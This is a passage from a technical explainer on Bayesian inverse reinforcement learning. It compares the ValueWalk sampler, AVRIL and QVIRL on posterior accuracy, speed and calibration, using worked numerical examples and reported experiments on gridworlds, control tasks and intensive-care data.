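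### Matching the values to the unknown rewards

The number of sampled values has to match the number of unknown rewards. If the reward depends only on the state, a grid with 9 squares and 5 actions has 9 rewards but 45 Q-values, and most tables of 45 numbers would imply different rewards for different actions in the same square. ValueWalk then samples the 9 state values instead and uses

R(s) = V(s) − γ max E[V(s')], where the maximum is over actions.

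The Q-values needed for the likelihood follow from Q(s,a) = R(s) + γ E[V(s')].

This makes the method awkward when rewards have more structure. Suppose a 64-square grid has only three unknown numbers, the penalties for mud, water and lava. Almost any choice of 64 state values would give two mud squares different penalties. Sampling the three penalties directly and planning for each proposal is more natural. *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* uses ValueWalk as the faster sampler for problems where every state has its own reward.

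The method also needs transition probabilities, because the inverse Bellman equation averages over next states. If they are unknown, one option is to estimate them by counting transitions in the demonstrations, and to calculate rewards only for state-action pairs that occur there. If Sam went to three parties and got sick after two of them, the estimated risk would be 67%, far from the true 30%, and the calculation would use that estimate as if it were exact.

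Bajgar and colleagues describe a more careful alternative that samples the transition probabilities along with the Q-values. It needs a prior over transitions, and the likelihood must include the probability of each recorded next state, which no longer cancels. The resulting spread of rewards reflects uncertainty about the environment as well as about the demonstrator's goals. However, this method has to sample many more unknowns, since every state-action pair has its own set of transition probabilities.

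### What Hamiltonian Monte Carlo adds

PolicyWalk has to take small random steps, because it would reject most large ones. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC) uses the gradient of the posterior, which gives the direction and steepness of its slope, to propose points that are far away but still probable.

Mukherjee and Vats (2026), in *Hamiltonian Monte Carlo for (Physics) Dummies*, explain the idea with a ball in a frictionless bowl. The height of the bowl at each point is minus the logarithm of the density, so probable values are at the bottom. The sampler gives the ball a random push, lets it roll for a while, and proposes the point it reaches. The ball can cross the whole bowl in one move, and because it slows on the way up, it doesn't run off into improbable regions. In ValueWalk, the ball's position is a complete table of Q-values.

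A computer has to simulate the rolling in short steps. In each step, it uses the slope to update the ball's momentum by half a step, moves the ball a full step, and updates the momentum by another half step. If the simulation were perfect, the ball's total energy would stay constant and every proposal could be accepted. The steps introduce a small error, which an accept-or-reject decision at the end corrects. When Mukherjee and Vats sampled a one-dimensional Gaussian using paths of the same total length, the sampler accepted 99.95% of proposals with steps of 0.1, 91.6% with steps of 1 and 0.4% with steps of 10. ValueWalk uses a common variant, the No-U-Turn Sampler, which stops each path when it begins to double back.

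The gradient is easy to calculate because every operation between the Q-values and the posterior density is simple arithmetic. For example, if a healthy Sam parties once and β = 1, raising the Q-value of partying increases the log probability of that choice at a rate of 0.35 per unit, and raising the Q-value of relaxing reduces it at the same rate. The prior also contributes to the gradient through the inverse Bellman equation, and standard software can combine these contributions automatically.

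HMC can also sample rewards directly, but each step along the path needs the gradient at a new reward, which requires the optimal policy for that reward. A path of 20 steps could therefore need 20 planning runs to produce one proposal, while sampling values needs none.

### The 3×3 gridworld

Bajgar and colleagues tested the method on the 3×3 grid described earlier, which is small enough for PolicyWalk to sample properly. The agent starts in the top left corner, and a hazard worth −30 lies between it and the +10 goal in the top right corner. The samplers received the transition probabilities and the 50 recorded steps. Each square had an independent Gaussian prior with mean 0 and standard deviation 10.

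ValueWalk collected 1,000 samples after 100 warm-up steps. R̂, a standard diagnostic that should be close to 1 when chains have mixed well, was at most 1.01 for every square. PolicyWalk collected a million samples because its successive samples are much more alike. The two sets of samples agreed, with Kolmogorov–Smirnov tests giving p-values above 0.2 for all nine squares.

The two programs compute the posterior by different methods, so a mistake in either would probably have made them disagree. However, with 1,000 samples, this kind of test can miss a gap of about four percentage points between two cumulative distributions. The tests also examined each square separately, so they would not have detected an error in how the squares' rewards depend on one another.

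Most of the posterior distributions were concentrated near the true rewards. The exception was the goal, whose reward could be positive or mildly negative. Plots of pairs of rewards show that the goal's reward was negative only in samples where other squares also had negative rewards.

The demonstrator never enters the hazard, so the evidence about it is indirect. Nearly all the samples give it a lower reward than the two squares below it, which explains the detour. But once the hazard is bad enough to avoid, making it worse changes the demonstrator's choices very little. The demonstrations therefore mainly set an upper limit on its reward, and the prior controls how far the distribution extends below that limit. A reward of −30 is unlikely under the prior, since it is three standard deviations from the mean. The hazard's distribution is strongly skewed, as expected when the evidence mainly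 sets an upper limit, and the joint distributions of some pairs of rewards have a sharp boundary that a Gaussian couldn't reproduce.

### Speed as the number of states grows

To compare speeds, Bajgar and colleagues also ran the samplers on 6×6 and 12×12 versions of the grid and measured the time per effective sample. Counting raw samples would be misleading, since a thousand nearly identical samples give little more information about the posterior than one. Stan's *effective sample size* explains that the effective sample size is the number of independent draws that would estimate a quantity as precisely as the sampler's draws do. The comparison includes PolicyWalk-HMC, a version of PolicyWalk that samples rewards with HMC but still plans for each one.

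| Seconds per effective sample | 9 states | 36 states | 144 states |
|---|---|---|---|
| PolicyWalk | 0.86 | 9.00 | 246.43 |
| PolicyWalk-HMC | 0.80 | 4.18 | 18.44 |
| ValueWalk | 0.20 | 0.71 | 0.77 |

At these rates, 1,000 effective samples for the 144-state grid would take PolicyWalk almost three days, PolicyWalk-HMC about five hours and ValueWalk 13 minutes.

PolicyWalk-HMC uses HMC but still samples rewards, so its row shows how much each change contributes to the speed-up. With 9 states, HMC alone makes almost no difference, and switching to values makes the sampler four times as fast. With 144 states, HMC alone makes it 13 times as fast, and sampling values makes it a further 24 times as fast. Together, the two changes make ValueWalk 320 times as fast as the original method.

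ValueWalk's time barely rises between 36 and 144 states, but this may not continue in larger environments. At these sizes, the software's fixed overhead may obscure the time spent on arithmetic. General-purpose methods for calculating a determinant need a number of operations proportional to the cube of the number of states, which is a few million for 144 states but about a trillion for 10,000. A program that uses a hard maximum can avoid much of this work by storing the determinant until the optimal policy changes. The table also covers only one family of gridworlds, and the average in the inverse Bellman equation takes longer to calculate in environments where actions lead to many possible states.

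### Continuous states

A table can't list every possible position and speed of a moving cart. For such problems, ValueWalk replaces the table with a small neural network that takes a state and gives a Q-value for each action. The sampler then proposes values for the network's weights. Each proposal gives Q-values for the recorded states, and the program calculates the likelihood from them as before. It calculates rewards only at a chosen set of evaluation points, often the recorded transitions.

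The prior is a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over functions, and here it makes similar states likely to have similar rewards. The user has to choose how quickly that similarity fades with distance. After sampling, a second Gaussian process can extend the inferred rewards to states between the evaluation points.

The average over next states usually becomes approximate too. With a simulator, the program can draw several possible next states and average their values. With only recorded transitions, it uses the next state that actually followed. In Sam's case, the estimated reward for a party would be 35.71 − 0.8 × 35.71 = 7.14 when Sam stayed healthy and 35.71 − 0.8 × 23.81 = 16.67 when Sam fell sick. The correct reward of 10 is the average over many parties. Bajgar and colleagues note in their 2026 paper that using a single next state is exact in a deterministic environment,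 and that in other environments similar transitions in a large dataset partly make up for the error.

The continuous version also leaves out the determinant, because the usual correction needs a square matrix and the number of network weights generally differs from the number of evaluation points. The choice of network and evaluation points therefore affects the distribution in ways that the stated prior doesn't describe. A long enough run still gives correct samples from the distribution that the program defines, but unlike in the finite case with a hard maximum, that distribution isn't the exact posterior for a prior on the reward function alone.

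For continuous actions, the sum in the Boltzmann formula becomes an integral, which ValueWalk approximates with a set of sampled actions. This works when an action consists of one or two numbers. A robot arm with seven joints would need far more samples to cover its possible movements.

### Control tasks and computing time

Bajgar and colleagues tested the continuous version on three simulated control tasks: balancing a pole on a moving cart (CartPole), swinging up a double pendulum (Acrobot) and landing a spacecraft (LunarLander). They compared it with behavioural cloning, energy-based distribution matching (another imitation method) and AVRIL, a faster Bayesian method by Chan and van der Schaar that fits neural networks instead of sampling. Each method learned from 1 to 15 demonstration trajectories, without a simulator. They used five different sets of demonstrations and scored each resulting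 policy over 300 episodes.

With 15 trajectories, both ValueWalk and AVRIL performed close to the expert's level, but ValueWalk reached that level with fewer. With more data, its predictions of the demonstrator's actions in 100 held-out trajectories also became more accurate and more confident. AVRIL's predictions improved consistently only on LunarLander. With little data there, it gave the demonstrator's actions an average log probability of about −10, equivalent to a probability of 0.005%, even though there are only four possible actions. Bajgar and colleagues suggest that ValueWalk does better with few demonstrations because it uses many possible Q-functions, whereas AVRIL uses only one.

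These results measure imitation, so they are weak evidence about whether the inferred rewards were correct. ValueWalk's policy chose the action with the highest median Q-value across its samples and didn't use the rewards. ValueWalk also used fewer hidden units than AVRIL (8 to 48, depending on the task, versus 128). AVRIL performed similarly or worse with networks of matching size, so size probably doesn't explain the difference in performance.

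ValueWalk took 2 to 19 hours to train on a graphics processor, while AVRIL took 1 to 5 minutes. ValueWalk's training is slow mostly because it takes many steps, 10,000 for LunarLander and 5,000 for each of the other tasks, after thousands of warm-up steps. The LunarLander network has only about 900 weights, far fewer than a network that learns from images would need. After training, choosing an action takes less than a millisecond, which is fast enough for most real-time control.

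Bajgar and colleagues argue that slow sampling is still useful for developing faster methods. A variational method has to assume a shape for the posterior, usually a Gaussian. Running ValueWalk first on a small version of the problem can reveal skew, sharp boundaries or strong correlations that the assumed shape would miss. Its samples can also be used as a reference to measure a faster method's error, as they were in the 100 random gridworlds.

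## Variational inference with neural networks: AVRIL

Approximate Variational Reward Imitation Learning (AVRIL) fits a simple distribution to the posterior by optimisation, an approach known as variational inference, instead of drawing samples from the posterior. It trains in minutes on control tasks that take ValueWalk hours. *Scalable Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Chan and van der Schaar, 2021) introduced AVRIL for settings such as intensive care, where the learner has only a record of what doctors did. Nobody knows the transition probabilities there, and trying out half-trained policies on patients would be unethical.

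### The evidence lower bound

Variational inference starts with a family of distributions, such as Gaussians, and searches for the member q closest to the posterior. The usual measure of closeness is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. KL(q‖p) is the average of ln q − ln p over draws from q. It is zero if the two distributions are the same and positive otherwise.

We can't calculate the divergence from q to the posterior directly, because we don't know the posterior. But Bayes' rule implies that

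ln P(demonstrations) = KL(q‖posterior) + ELBO, where

ELBO = E[ln P(demonstrations|R)] − KL(q‖prior), with R drawn from q.

P(demonstrations), known as the evidence, is the probability of the demonstrations averaged over the prior. It doesn't depend on q, so any change to q that raises the ELBO lowers the KL divergence between q and the posterior by the same amount. A KL divergence is never negative, so the ELBO can't exceed the logarithm of the evidence, which is why it is called the evidence lower bound.

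The earlier demonstrator picked the first of two actions four times out of five. Under three equally likely rewards, this record had probabilities of 0.077, 0.031 and 0.004. The average is 0.037, and its logarithm is −3.289.

| Choice of q | Average log-likelihood | KL from prior | ELBO |
|---|---|---|---|
| One third on each reward | −3.866 | 0 | −3.866 |
| Everything on the best-fitting reward | −2.566 | 1.099 | −3.665 |
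| The exact posterior (69%, 28%, 3%) | −2.920 | 0.369 | −3.289 |

The exact posterior best balances fitting the data against staying close to the prior, and it reaches the bound. Keeping the prior ignores the data, while putting all the probability on one reward fits the data best but incurs a large penalty for moving so far from the prior.

If q is restricted to a family of distributions, it usually can't match the posterior, and minimizing KL(q‖posterior) rather than the reverse divergence then makes q too narrow. KL(q‖posterior) is very large if q gives probability to rewards with almost no posterior probability, but much smaller if q leaves out some plausible rewards. For example, suppose the posterior over two rewards is Gaussian with a correlation of 0.9. The best approximation that treats them as independent has the correct means, but its standard deviations are 44% of the correct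 ones.

### AVRIL's objective

The average log-likelihood is the slow part of computing the ELBO. Each reward drawn from q has its own Q-values, so a planner would have to run for every draw. Improving q by gradient ascent would also require the derivative of the planner's output with respect to the reward. In environments too large for a table, planning means training a neural network, which can take hours for a single reward.

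Chan and van der Schaar instead train one Q-function alongside the reward distribution. A reward network takes a state, or a state and an action, and outputs the mean and variance of a Gaussian distribution over the reward there. A Q-network takes a state and outputs a Q-value for each action. Training adjusts both networks to maximise a single objective. For each recorded state-action pair (s,a) and the pair (s',a') that follows it, the objective adds up three terms:

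- The imitation term is the log probability of the recorded action when the Q-network's outputs are put into the Boltzmann formula. It trains the Q-network to predict what the demonstrator did, and on its own it would amount to behavioural cloning.
- The prior penalty is −KL(q(R(s,a))‖prior). For a Gaussian with mean μ and variance σ², and a prior with mean 0 and variance 1, it equals −½(μ² + σ² − 1 − ln σ²). It keeps the inferred reward close to the prior.
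- The consistency term is λ ln q(Q(s,a) − γQ(s',a')). The difference in brackets is the reward that the Q-network implies for this step, and the term is high if the reward network considers that reward likely. A larger λ ties the two networks together more tightly.

Behavioural cloning leaves the overall level of the Q-values in each state undetermined, the same freedom that let us choose any V for Sam. AVRIL removes this freedom. Chan and van der Schaar prove that if the reward network's mean equals the implied reward and the prior is a standard Gaussian, the prior penalty contains −½(Q(s,a) − γQ(s',a'))². Training therefore favours Q-values that imply small rewards. For Sam, this would favour something like the short-sighted reward, whose entries are smaller than the true reward's.

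Each training step draws a batch of recorded transitions, calculates the gradient of the objective and adjusts both networks. AVRIL needs no planner because it improves the Q-network a little at every step instead of solving for Q-values again for each candidate reward. It doesn't need the environment either, since the record already contains every next state and action in the objective. Chan and van der Schaar estimate that training is faster than MCMC by a factor roughly equal to the number of samples MCMC would need.

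### What the approximations lose

Using one Q-function for a whole distribution of rewards is the most drastic shortcut, and Chan and van der Schaar call it "theoretically suspect". An exact posterior spreads probability over the different choices of V that explain Sam's weekends, but a single Q-function removes this uncertainty because it fixes V and therefore all four rewards. The objective is also no longer guaranteed to be a lower bound on the evidence.

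The reward network still outputs a variance, but λ largely determines it. Suppose the environment is deterministic and the mean matches the implied reward exactly. The consistency term then rises as the variance shrinks, while the prior penalty holds it back. Setting the derivative of their sum to zero gives

σ² = (1 − λ) × prior variance.

If the prior has a standard deviation of 5, AVRIL's standard deviation is 3.5 with λ = 0.5 and 0.5 with λ = 0.99. When λ is 1 or more, it collapses to zero and the objective can grow without limit. AVRIL's standard deviation doesn't depend on the number of demonstrations, because each recorded transition adds one copy of both terms, whereas an exact posterior would narrow as evidence accumulated.

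Random transitions cause a different error. As with ValueWalk, a single party implies a reward of 7.14 if Sam stays healthy and 16.67 if Sam falls sick. The consistency term fits the reward network's Gaussian to these individual values, which have a standard deviation of 4.4. The values vary because Sam's illness is random, so the spread would remain even if the learner knew the reward.

AVRIL also uses the Q-value of the action the demonstrator took next, whereas the inverse Bellman equation uses that of the best action. Chan and van der Schaar define Q as the value of following the demonstrator's own policy, so this is consistent with their model, but their Q differs from the optimal Q-values used elsewhere. If Sam mistakenly parties while sick, the implied reward for the previous party is 18.11 instead of 16.67. With β = 1 and the optimal Q-values, such mistakes raise the average implied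 reward for partying while healthy only from 10 to 10.18.

AVRIL's Gaussian approximation can't represent posteriors that are skewed or have several peaks. It also gives each reward a separate mean and variance, so it can't represent dependence between rewards, such as that between the goal and the other squares in the 3×3 gridworld.

States missing from the demonstrations do not appear in any of the three terms. If the program stores rewards in a table, the entries for these states keep their starting values, which ideally match the prior. A neural network extrapolates from the demonstrated states, and the objective does not penalize unreasonable means and variances elsewhere.

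### Tests by Chan and van der Schaar

On the three control tasks, AVRIL sometimes needed more demonstrations than some methods designed only for imitation. To examine the rewards themselves, Chan and van der Schaar used a 10×10 gridworld whose only reward is in the bottom right corner. They replaced both networks with tables and published four heatmaps: the true reward, how often the demonstrator visited each square, and the mean and standard deviation of the inferred reward. They scaled the values, so readers can only use them to compare squares.

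The corner has the highest inferred mean, 1.0, and nearly all the other squares have means close to zero. However, two squares without reward have means of 0.8 and 0.5. One is on the right-hand edge, two squares above the goal, and the other is on the bottom edge, four squares to the left of the goal. Their standard deviations are also 0.8 and 0.5, so the estimates at least come with substantial uncertainty.

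Chan and van der Schaar point out that the map of standard deviations looks like a negative of the map of visits. Squares that the demonstrator rarely or never visited mostly have standard deviations between 0.8 and 1.0, while most of the well-travelled left-hand column is at zero. The goal is an exception, since it is the most visited square but has a standard deviation of 0.5.

This pattern is reassuring about unvisited squares, but weak evidence that the uncertainty is correct. Visiting a square often doesn't reveal its reward. In the 3×3 gridworld, even repeated visits to the goal didn't determine the sign of its reward. A program that reduced its standard deviation with every visit, regardless of what the visit revealed, would produce a similar map. Checking the standard deviations requires an exact posterior, which this experiment didn't include.

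The main test used daily records of patients' condition and treatment from MIMIC-III, an intensive-care database. In one task, the methods predicted whether doctors would put a patient on a ventilator. In the other, they also predicted whether the patient would get antibiotics, which made four possible actions. Nobody knows the doctors' true reward, so Chan and van der Schaar could only score how well each method predicted treatments in records it wasn't trained on.

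The table shows accuracy and AUC. For a yes-or-no decision, AUC is the probability that a method scores a random case where doctors used the treatment higher than a random case where they didn't. Energy-based distribution matching was the strongest existing imitation method in the comparison.

| Method | Ventilator: accuracy | Ventilator: AUC | Ventilator and antibiotics: accuracy | Ventilator and antibiotics: AUC |
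|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural cloning | 0.873 | 0.916 | 0.700 | 0.864 |
| Energy-based distribution matching | 0.882 | 0.920 | 0.716 | 0.873 |
| AVRIL | 0.891 | 0.917 | 0.754 | 0.884 |
| New policy trained on AVRIL's reward | 0.875 | 0.904 | 0.718 | 0.864 |

AVRIL's scores show that the prior penalty and consistency term help imitation, particularly in the harder task, but they don't test the reward directly because the policy comes from the Q-network. For the last row, Chan and van der Schaar treated AVRIL's learned reward as the true one and trained a new Q-network on it, still using only the recorded data. The new policy was about as accurate as behavioural cloning on the ventilator task and slightly more accurate when the task also included antibiotics.

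The learned reward therefore contains enough information to recover most of the doctors' behaviour, but so would every other reward in the same family, including a short-sighted one that gives a high score to whatever doctors usually do. Chan and van der Schaar note part of this problem: if the reward depends on the action, some information about future consequences can end up in the reward instead of the policy. A stronger test would use the reward to predict decisions under changed conditions, such as a new treatment that alters how patients recover.

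They also inspected the rewards for medical plausibility. For an otherwise average patient, the reward for ventilation rises as blood oxygen falls below the intensive-care average. When they restricted the reward to a weighted sum of measurements, blood pressure had the most influence. Both results make sense. A nonsensical result would have been a warning, but many rewards that make different predictions elsewhere could also pass this check.

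Later work on language models is also limited by the lack of a true reward. Cai, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Approximated Variational Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Model Alignment*, treat the text so far as the state and the next token, a word or part of a word, as the action. Adding a token always leads to the same new text, so the random-transition error doesn't arise. They tested whether the inferred reward was higher for the response that people preferred. On a dataset about helpfulness, using the small model GPT-2, it was higher in 72.4% of pairs, against 69.4% for the standard Bradley–Terry method. They also compared the quality of text from models trained on the reward. These scores measure agreement with human choices, so they can't show how close the reward is to a true one or whether its standard deviations are right.

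### Comparison with the exact posterior

Bajgar and colleagues ran AVRIL on the 3×3 gridworld with a +10 goal and a −30 hazard, where PolicyWalk and ValueWalk had agreed on the posterior. AVRIL converged in 43 seconds. At the speed reported earlier, ValueWalk needs about 200 seconds for 1,000 effective samples, so AVRIL saves little time on a problem this small.

For some squares, AVRIL's reward distributions were much narrower than the exact ones. Bajgar and colleagues had to magnify the reward axis about fourfold to plot them. The true rewards of both the goal and the hazard were extremely unlikely under the fitted distributions. They attribute the narrowness to the single Q-function, which lets the reward vary only slightly around the values it implies. AVRIL's Gaussian distributions also didn't capture the skew in the hazard's exact posterior.

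AVRIL inferred a reward for the hazard that was no lower than for most other squares. The demonstrator never entered the hazard, so AVRIL never updated the hazard's value. A method can learn from the demonstrator's detour only if it has information that the shorter route leads through the hazard.

Bajgar and colleagues therefore built a model-based version that uses the known transition probabilities. It applies the prior penalty to every square and the consistency term to every state-action pair. It also averages over the possible next states instead of using only the observed one. From the demonstrator's detour, this version infers a low Q-value for stepping towards the hazard, and from that a low reward for the hazard itself. It also no longer counts randomness in the transitions as uncertainty about the reward. In their 2026 paper, they also replace the demonstrator's next action with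 the best one. But the model-based version still has only one Q-function and a separate Gaussian for each reward.

These remaining faults had large effects on a second 3×3 grid, where the goal was worth 100, the hazard was worth −30 and the prior had a standard deviation of 66. The learner saw five trajectories. With λ = 0.2, model-based AVRIL's rewards stayed centred near zero in almost every square. In five of the nine squares, their standard deviation was below 0.2, whereas the exact posterior's was between 40 and 64.

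AVRIL nevertheless predicted actions consistent with the demonstrations, so a test of imitation alone would have missed the error. With β = 1, a gap of 5 between two Q-values already makes the better action 99.3% likely, so a reward of 100 predicts the behaviour hardly any better than a much smaller one. The exact posterior includes both large and small rewards, whereas AVRIL learns a single Q-function with small values.

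Changing λ didn't solve the problem. With λ = 0.1 the distributions went back to roughly the prior, and with λ = 0.5 the standard deviation fell below 0.001 in eight of the nine squares. The formula above would put the collapse at λ = 1, but only if the program counts both terms equally often. Bajgar and colleagues (2024) describe counting the prior penalty once per square and the consistency term five times, once for each action. If their later program did the same, λ would have five times the effect and the collapse would begin at 0.2, which fits these results. In that case, a value of λ that works in one environment could fail in another with more actions.

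Chan and van der Schaar give no rule for choosing λ, and an offline user has no exact posterior to tune it against. The overconfidence extends beyond the 3×3 grids to the 100 random gridworlds, where the model-based version's 90% intervals contained the true reward only 52% of the time.

The comparison is partly unfair to AVRIL, as Bajgar and colleagues acknowledge, because the samplers knew the transition probabilities and the original AVRIL was built to work without them. The offline version of ValueWalk would have missed the hazard too. Bajgar and colleagues object that working only from demonstrations gives up much of the advantage that inferring a reward has over copying behaviour. The objection is fair, but a hospital may have only demonstrations to work from.

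The narrow distributions are harder to justify. Not knowing the transition probabilities makes the reward more uncertain on average, so an exact offline posterior should usually be wider than the exact posteriors on these grids. Chan and van der Schaar want to estimate uncertainty partly so that a program can avoid risky treatments, but a distribution that is far too narrow could make a risky treatment look safe.

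## Variational inference over optimal values: QVIRL

AVRIL's distributions are too narrow mainly because it learns a single Q-function. Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning (QVIRL), which Bajgar and colleagues presented in August 2026, instead fits a Gaussian distribution to the optimal Q-values. It then calculates the reward distribution from that Gaussian, much as ValueWalk derives rewards from values. It trains in minutes because, like AVRIL, it uses optimisation instead of sampling.

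Each training step goes as follows:

1. A neural network called the encoder outputs a mean, a variance and an embedding for each Q-value. The embedding is a short list of numbers, four in the paper's experiments.
2. A kernel, a function that measures similarity, turns each pair of embeddings into a correlation between the two Q-values.
3. Clark's formula approximates the highest Q-value in each next state by a Gaussian.
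4. The inverse Bellman equation turns these Gaussians into a Gaussian distribution over rewards.
5. A closed-form approximation gives the average probability of each recorded action over the Q-value distribution.
6. The program adjusts the encoder to make the recorded actions more probable while keeping the reward distribution close to the prior.

### Why Q-values need correlations

Sam's action frequencies determine the gap between two Q-values in the same state but not their overall level. A good posterior should therefore be fairly narrow over the gap and much wider over the level, which independent Gaussians can't represent.

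Suppose a state has two actions whose Q-values have means of 5 and 4 and standard deviations of 2. If the Q-values are independent, the gap between them has a standard deviation of 2.83, and the second action has a 36% chance of being better. If their correlation is 0.9 and their individual standard deviations are still 2, the gap's standard deviation is only 0.89 and the chance falls to 13%.

Correlations between states matter too, because a reward is the difference between a Q-value and the discounted value of the next state. If both values are very uncertain but always move together, the reward can still be quite certain.

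### Clark's formula for the better of two actions

The inverse Bellman equation needs the value of the next state, which is the maximum of several uncertain Q-values. Clark (1961), in *The Greatest of a Finite Set of Random Variables*, gave formulas for the maximum of two jointly Gaussian variables and approximations for more than two. For means μ₁ and μ₂, standard deviations σ₁ and σ₂, and correlation ρ, first calculate

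a² = σ₁² + σ₂² − 2ρσ₁σ₂ and α = (μ₁ − μ₂)/a.

Here a is the standard deviation of the gap. The mean of the maximum is then

E[max] = μ₁Φ(α) + μ₂Φ(−α) + aφ(α),

where Φ(α) is the probability that a standard Gaussian variable falls below α, and φ(α) is its density there. The variance comes from a similar formula for the average square:

E[max²] = (μ₁² + σ₁²)Φ(α) + (μ₂² + σ₂²)Φ(−α) + (μ₁ + μ₂)aφ(α).

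For our two actions, the results are:

| | Correlation 0 | Correlation 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation of the gap, a | 2.83 | 0.89 |
| α | 0.35 | 1.12 |
| Chance that the first action is better, Φ(α) | 0.64 | 0.87 |
| Extra term, aφ(α) | 1.06 | 0.19 |
| Mean of the maximum | 5.70 | 5.06 |
| Standard deviation of the maximum | 1.68 | 1.98 |

The mean of the maximum is above 5 because the second action is sometimes better, and the agent would then choose it. If the true correlation were 0.9 and a program assumed independence, it would overestimate the state's value by 0.64. With γ = 0.9, it would then underestimate the reward for the step into that state by 0.58.

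The mean and variance are exact for two actions, but the maximum of two Gaussians isn't Gaussian. QVIRL replaces it with a Gaussian that has the same mean and variance, takes the maximum of that and the third action's value, and repeats this for any remaining actions. *Expectation Propagation on the Maximum of Correlated Normal Variables* (Hennig, 2009) describes this procedure as a heuristic and notes that the computation it requires grows with the square of the number of variables. The order of the comparisons can affect the result. *Propagating Elevation-Map Uncertainty Through the Contact Maximum in Closed Form* (2026), which applies the same procedure to maps of terrain height, found that changing the order typically moved the mean by less than 0.1% and the standard deviation by less than 0.35%.

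A cruder shortcut uses the distribution of the action with the highest mean. In our example, this gives the state a mean value of 5 whatever the correlation. Bajgar and colleagues tried the shortcut on a 3×3 gridworld and got nearly the same reward distributions in seven of the nine squares. In the other two, the best next action was uncertain, so the shortcut underestimated the next state's value and overestimated the reward. They recommend it as a first version when implementing the method.

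### From values to a Gaussian reward

Suppose an action always leads to the state in the right-hand column of the table, and its own Q-value has a mean of 6 and a standard deviation of 2. The mean reward is 6 − 0.9 × 5.06 = 1.45. The variance is

Var(R) = Var(Q) + γ² Var(V) − 2γ Cov(Q,V),

where V is the value of the next state. To find the covariance, Clark's method treats V as a weighted average of the next state's Q-values, with the chances of each being the better one, 0.87 and 0.13, as weights. If the first Q-value has a correlation of 0.8 with both of them, the covariance is 3.2 and the reward's standard deviation is 1.20. Without the covariance it would be 2.68. When an action can lead to several states, the calculation also includes the covariances between their values.

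The reward distribution therefore follows directly from the Q-value distribution, so QVIRL doesn't need AVRIL's λ to tie the two together.

In a finite MDP, a table can replace the encoder. If the reward depends only on the state, the program can also work with state values, as ValueWalk does. For 64 squares, it then fits 64 means and a 64×64 covariance matrix. This version presumably ran on the random gridworlds. If so, the comparison with the exact posterior tested the Gaussian calculations but not the encoder.

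The Gaussian shape is still a restriction. On the 3×3 grid with a goal worth 100 and a hazard worth −30, QVIRL's distributions over state values fitted the ValueWalk samples well. The fit for rewards was worse because many of the sampled distributions had a longer tail of low rewards, but QVIRL roughly matched their means and variances.

### Averaging the likelihood

The Boltzmann formula gives an action's probability for one set of Q-values. QVIRL needs the average over a whole distribution, which has no exact formula. It borrows an approximation from Lu, Ie and Sha (2020), in *Mean-Field Approximation to Gaussian-Softmax Integral with Application to Uncertainty Estimation*, who used it to make neural-network classifiers less overconfident. With two actions, the probability of the first is approximately

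1 / (1 + exp(−βΔ / √(1 + 3β²a²/π²))),

where Δ is the mean gap between the Q-values and a is its standard deviation, as before. In our example with β = 2, the first action would have a probability of 88% if we knew both Q-values exactly. The formula gives 81% with a correlation of 0.9 and 65% with independent Q-values. Uncertainty about the gap pulls the prediction towards 50%, but uncertainty about the shared level has no effect.

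With more than two actions, the formula adds up a term for each rival action, and the resulting probabilities need not sum to one. Lu and colleagues rescale them so that they do, but the formula in the QVIRL paper omits this step. For two actions, Bajgar and colleagues found that the formula agreed reasonably well with averages of 10,000 random draws, though less well as the correlation fell. They also tried training directly on random draws, which was slower and less stable and produced worse policies, although they didn't tune it extensively.

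QVIRL's objective is also an approximation. The evidence lower bound uses the average of the log probability, while QVIRL takes the log of the average probability, one action at a time. This puts a smaller penalty on rewards that explain the data badly. In the earlier example, where the demonstrator picked the first of two actions four times out of five, the exact posterior over the three candidate rewards was 69%, 28% and 3%. Maximising QVIRL's kind of objective, with no Gaussian restriction, gives 63%, 26% and 11%. QVIRL can therefore leave too much probability on poor explanations, the opposite of AVRIL's error.

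### Accuracy on 100 random gridworlds

The main test uses the 100 random 8×8 gridworlds described earlier, with five demonstrations of five steps and β = 2. The reference is 5,000 ValueWalk samples per gridworld. The agent has five actions, including staying put, and the environment replaces its chosen action with a random one 10% of the time. The discount factor is 0.9, and every method is given the transition probabilities.

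According to the supplement, Bajgar and colleagues drew each square's reward from a Gaussian with mean −1 and standard deviation 3, used the same distribution as the prior, and gave the methods the correct β. This match matters for coverage because, as *Bayesian Workflow* (2020) points out, credible intervals are in general calibrated only on average over the prior. With a different prior, even exact intervals could have missed the 90% target.

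The match isn't perfect, however. After drawing the rewards, Bajgar and colleagues made each square terminal with a probability of 10%, then also made the tenth of squares with the highest rewards terminal. About half the terminal squares are therefore in that top tenth. The learner is given the locations of the terminal squares, but its prior doesn't account for their tendency to have higher rewards.

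Bajgar and colleagues used the model-based version of AVRIL. They gave it an advantage in tuning by choosing its λ to minimise the Wasserstein distance from the ValueWalk samples on ten other gridworlds.

| Measure | ValueWalk | QVIRL | AVRIL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wasserstein distance from ValueWalk | 0 | 0.486 | 1.704 |
| Log density of the true reward | −2.432 | −2.437 | −7.568 |
| Coverage of 90% intervals for rewards | 0.888 | 0.901 | 0.521 |
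| Coverage of 90% intervals for action probabilities | 0.910 | 0.913 | 0.727 |
| Total variation distance from ValueWalk's predicted policy | 0 | 0.207 | 0.250 |

QVIRL's reward distributions are much closer to the reference than AVRIL's, with a Wasserstein distance of about a sixth of the prior's standard deviation, compared with more than half for AVRIL. A correctly centred Gaussian would have AVRIL's coverage of 52% if its intervals were 43% as wide as they should be, but AVRIL's means are also wrong because they stay too close to the prior mean.

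The coverage and log density figures show that QVIRL is not overconfident, but they barely test whether it has learned anything. The prior alone would have 90% coverage and an average log density of −2.52 per square. ValueWalk and QVIRL improve on that log density by less than 0.1, because 25 steps of behaviour give little information about most squares. AVRIL would have scored better on both measures if it had returned the prior.

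ValueWalk's coverage is three standard errors below 90%. The missing clue about terminal squares may explain this, or the samples may not represent the posterior perfectly. *Coverage is not enough* (2026) describes a finer test, simulation-based calibration, that would help distinguish these explanations. The test records where the true value ranks among the posterior samples. If the true rewards ranked too high too often, for example, that would reveal a bias that can't be seen from a single coverage figure.

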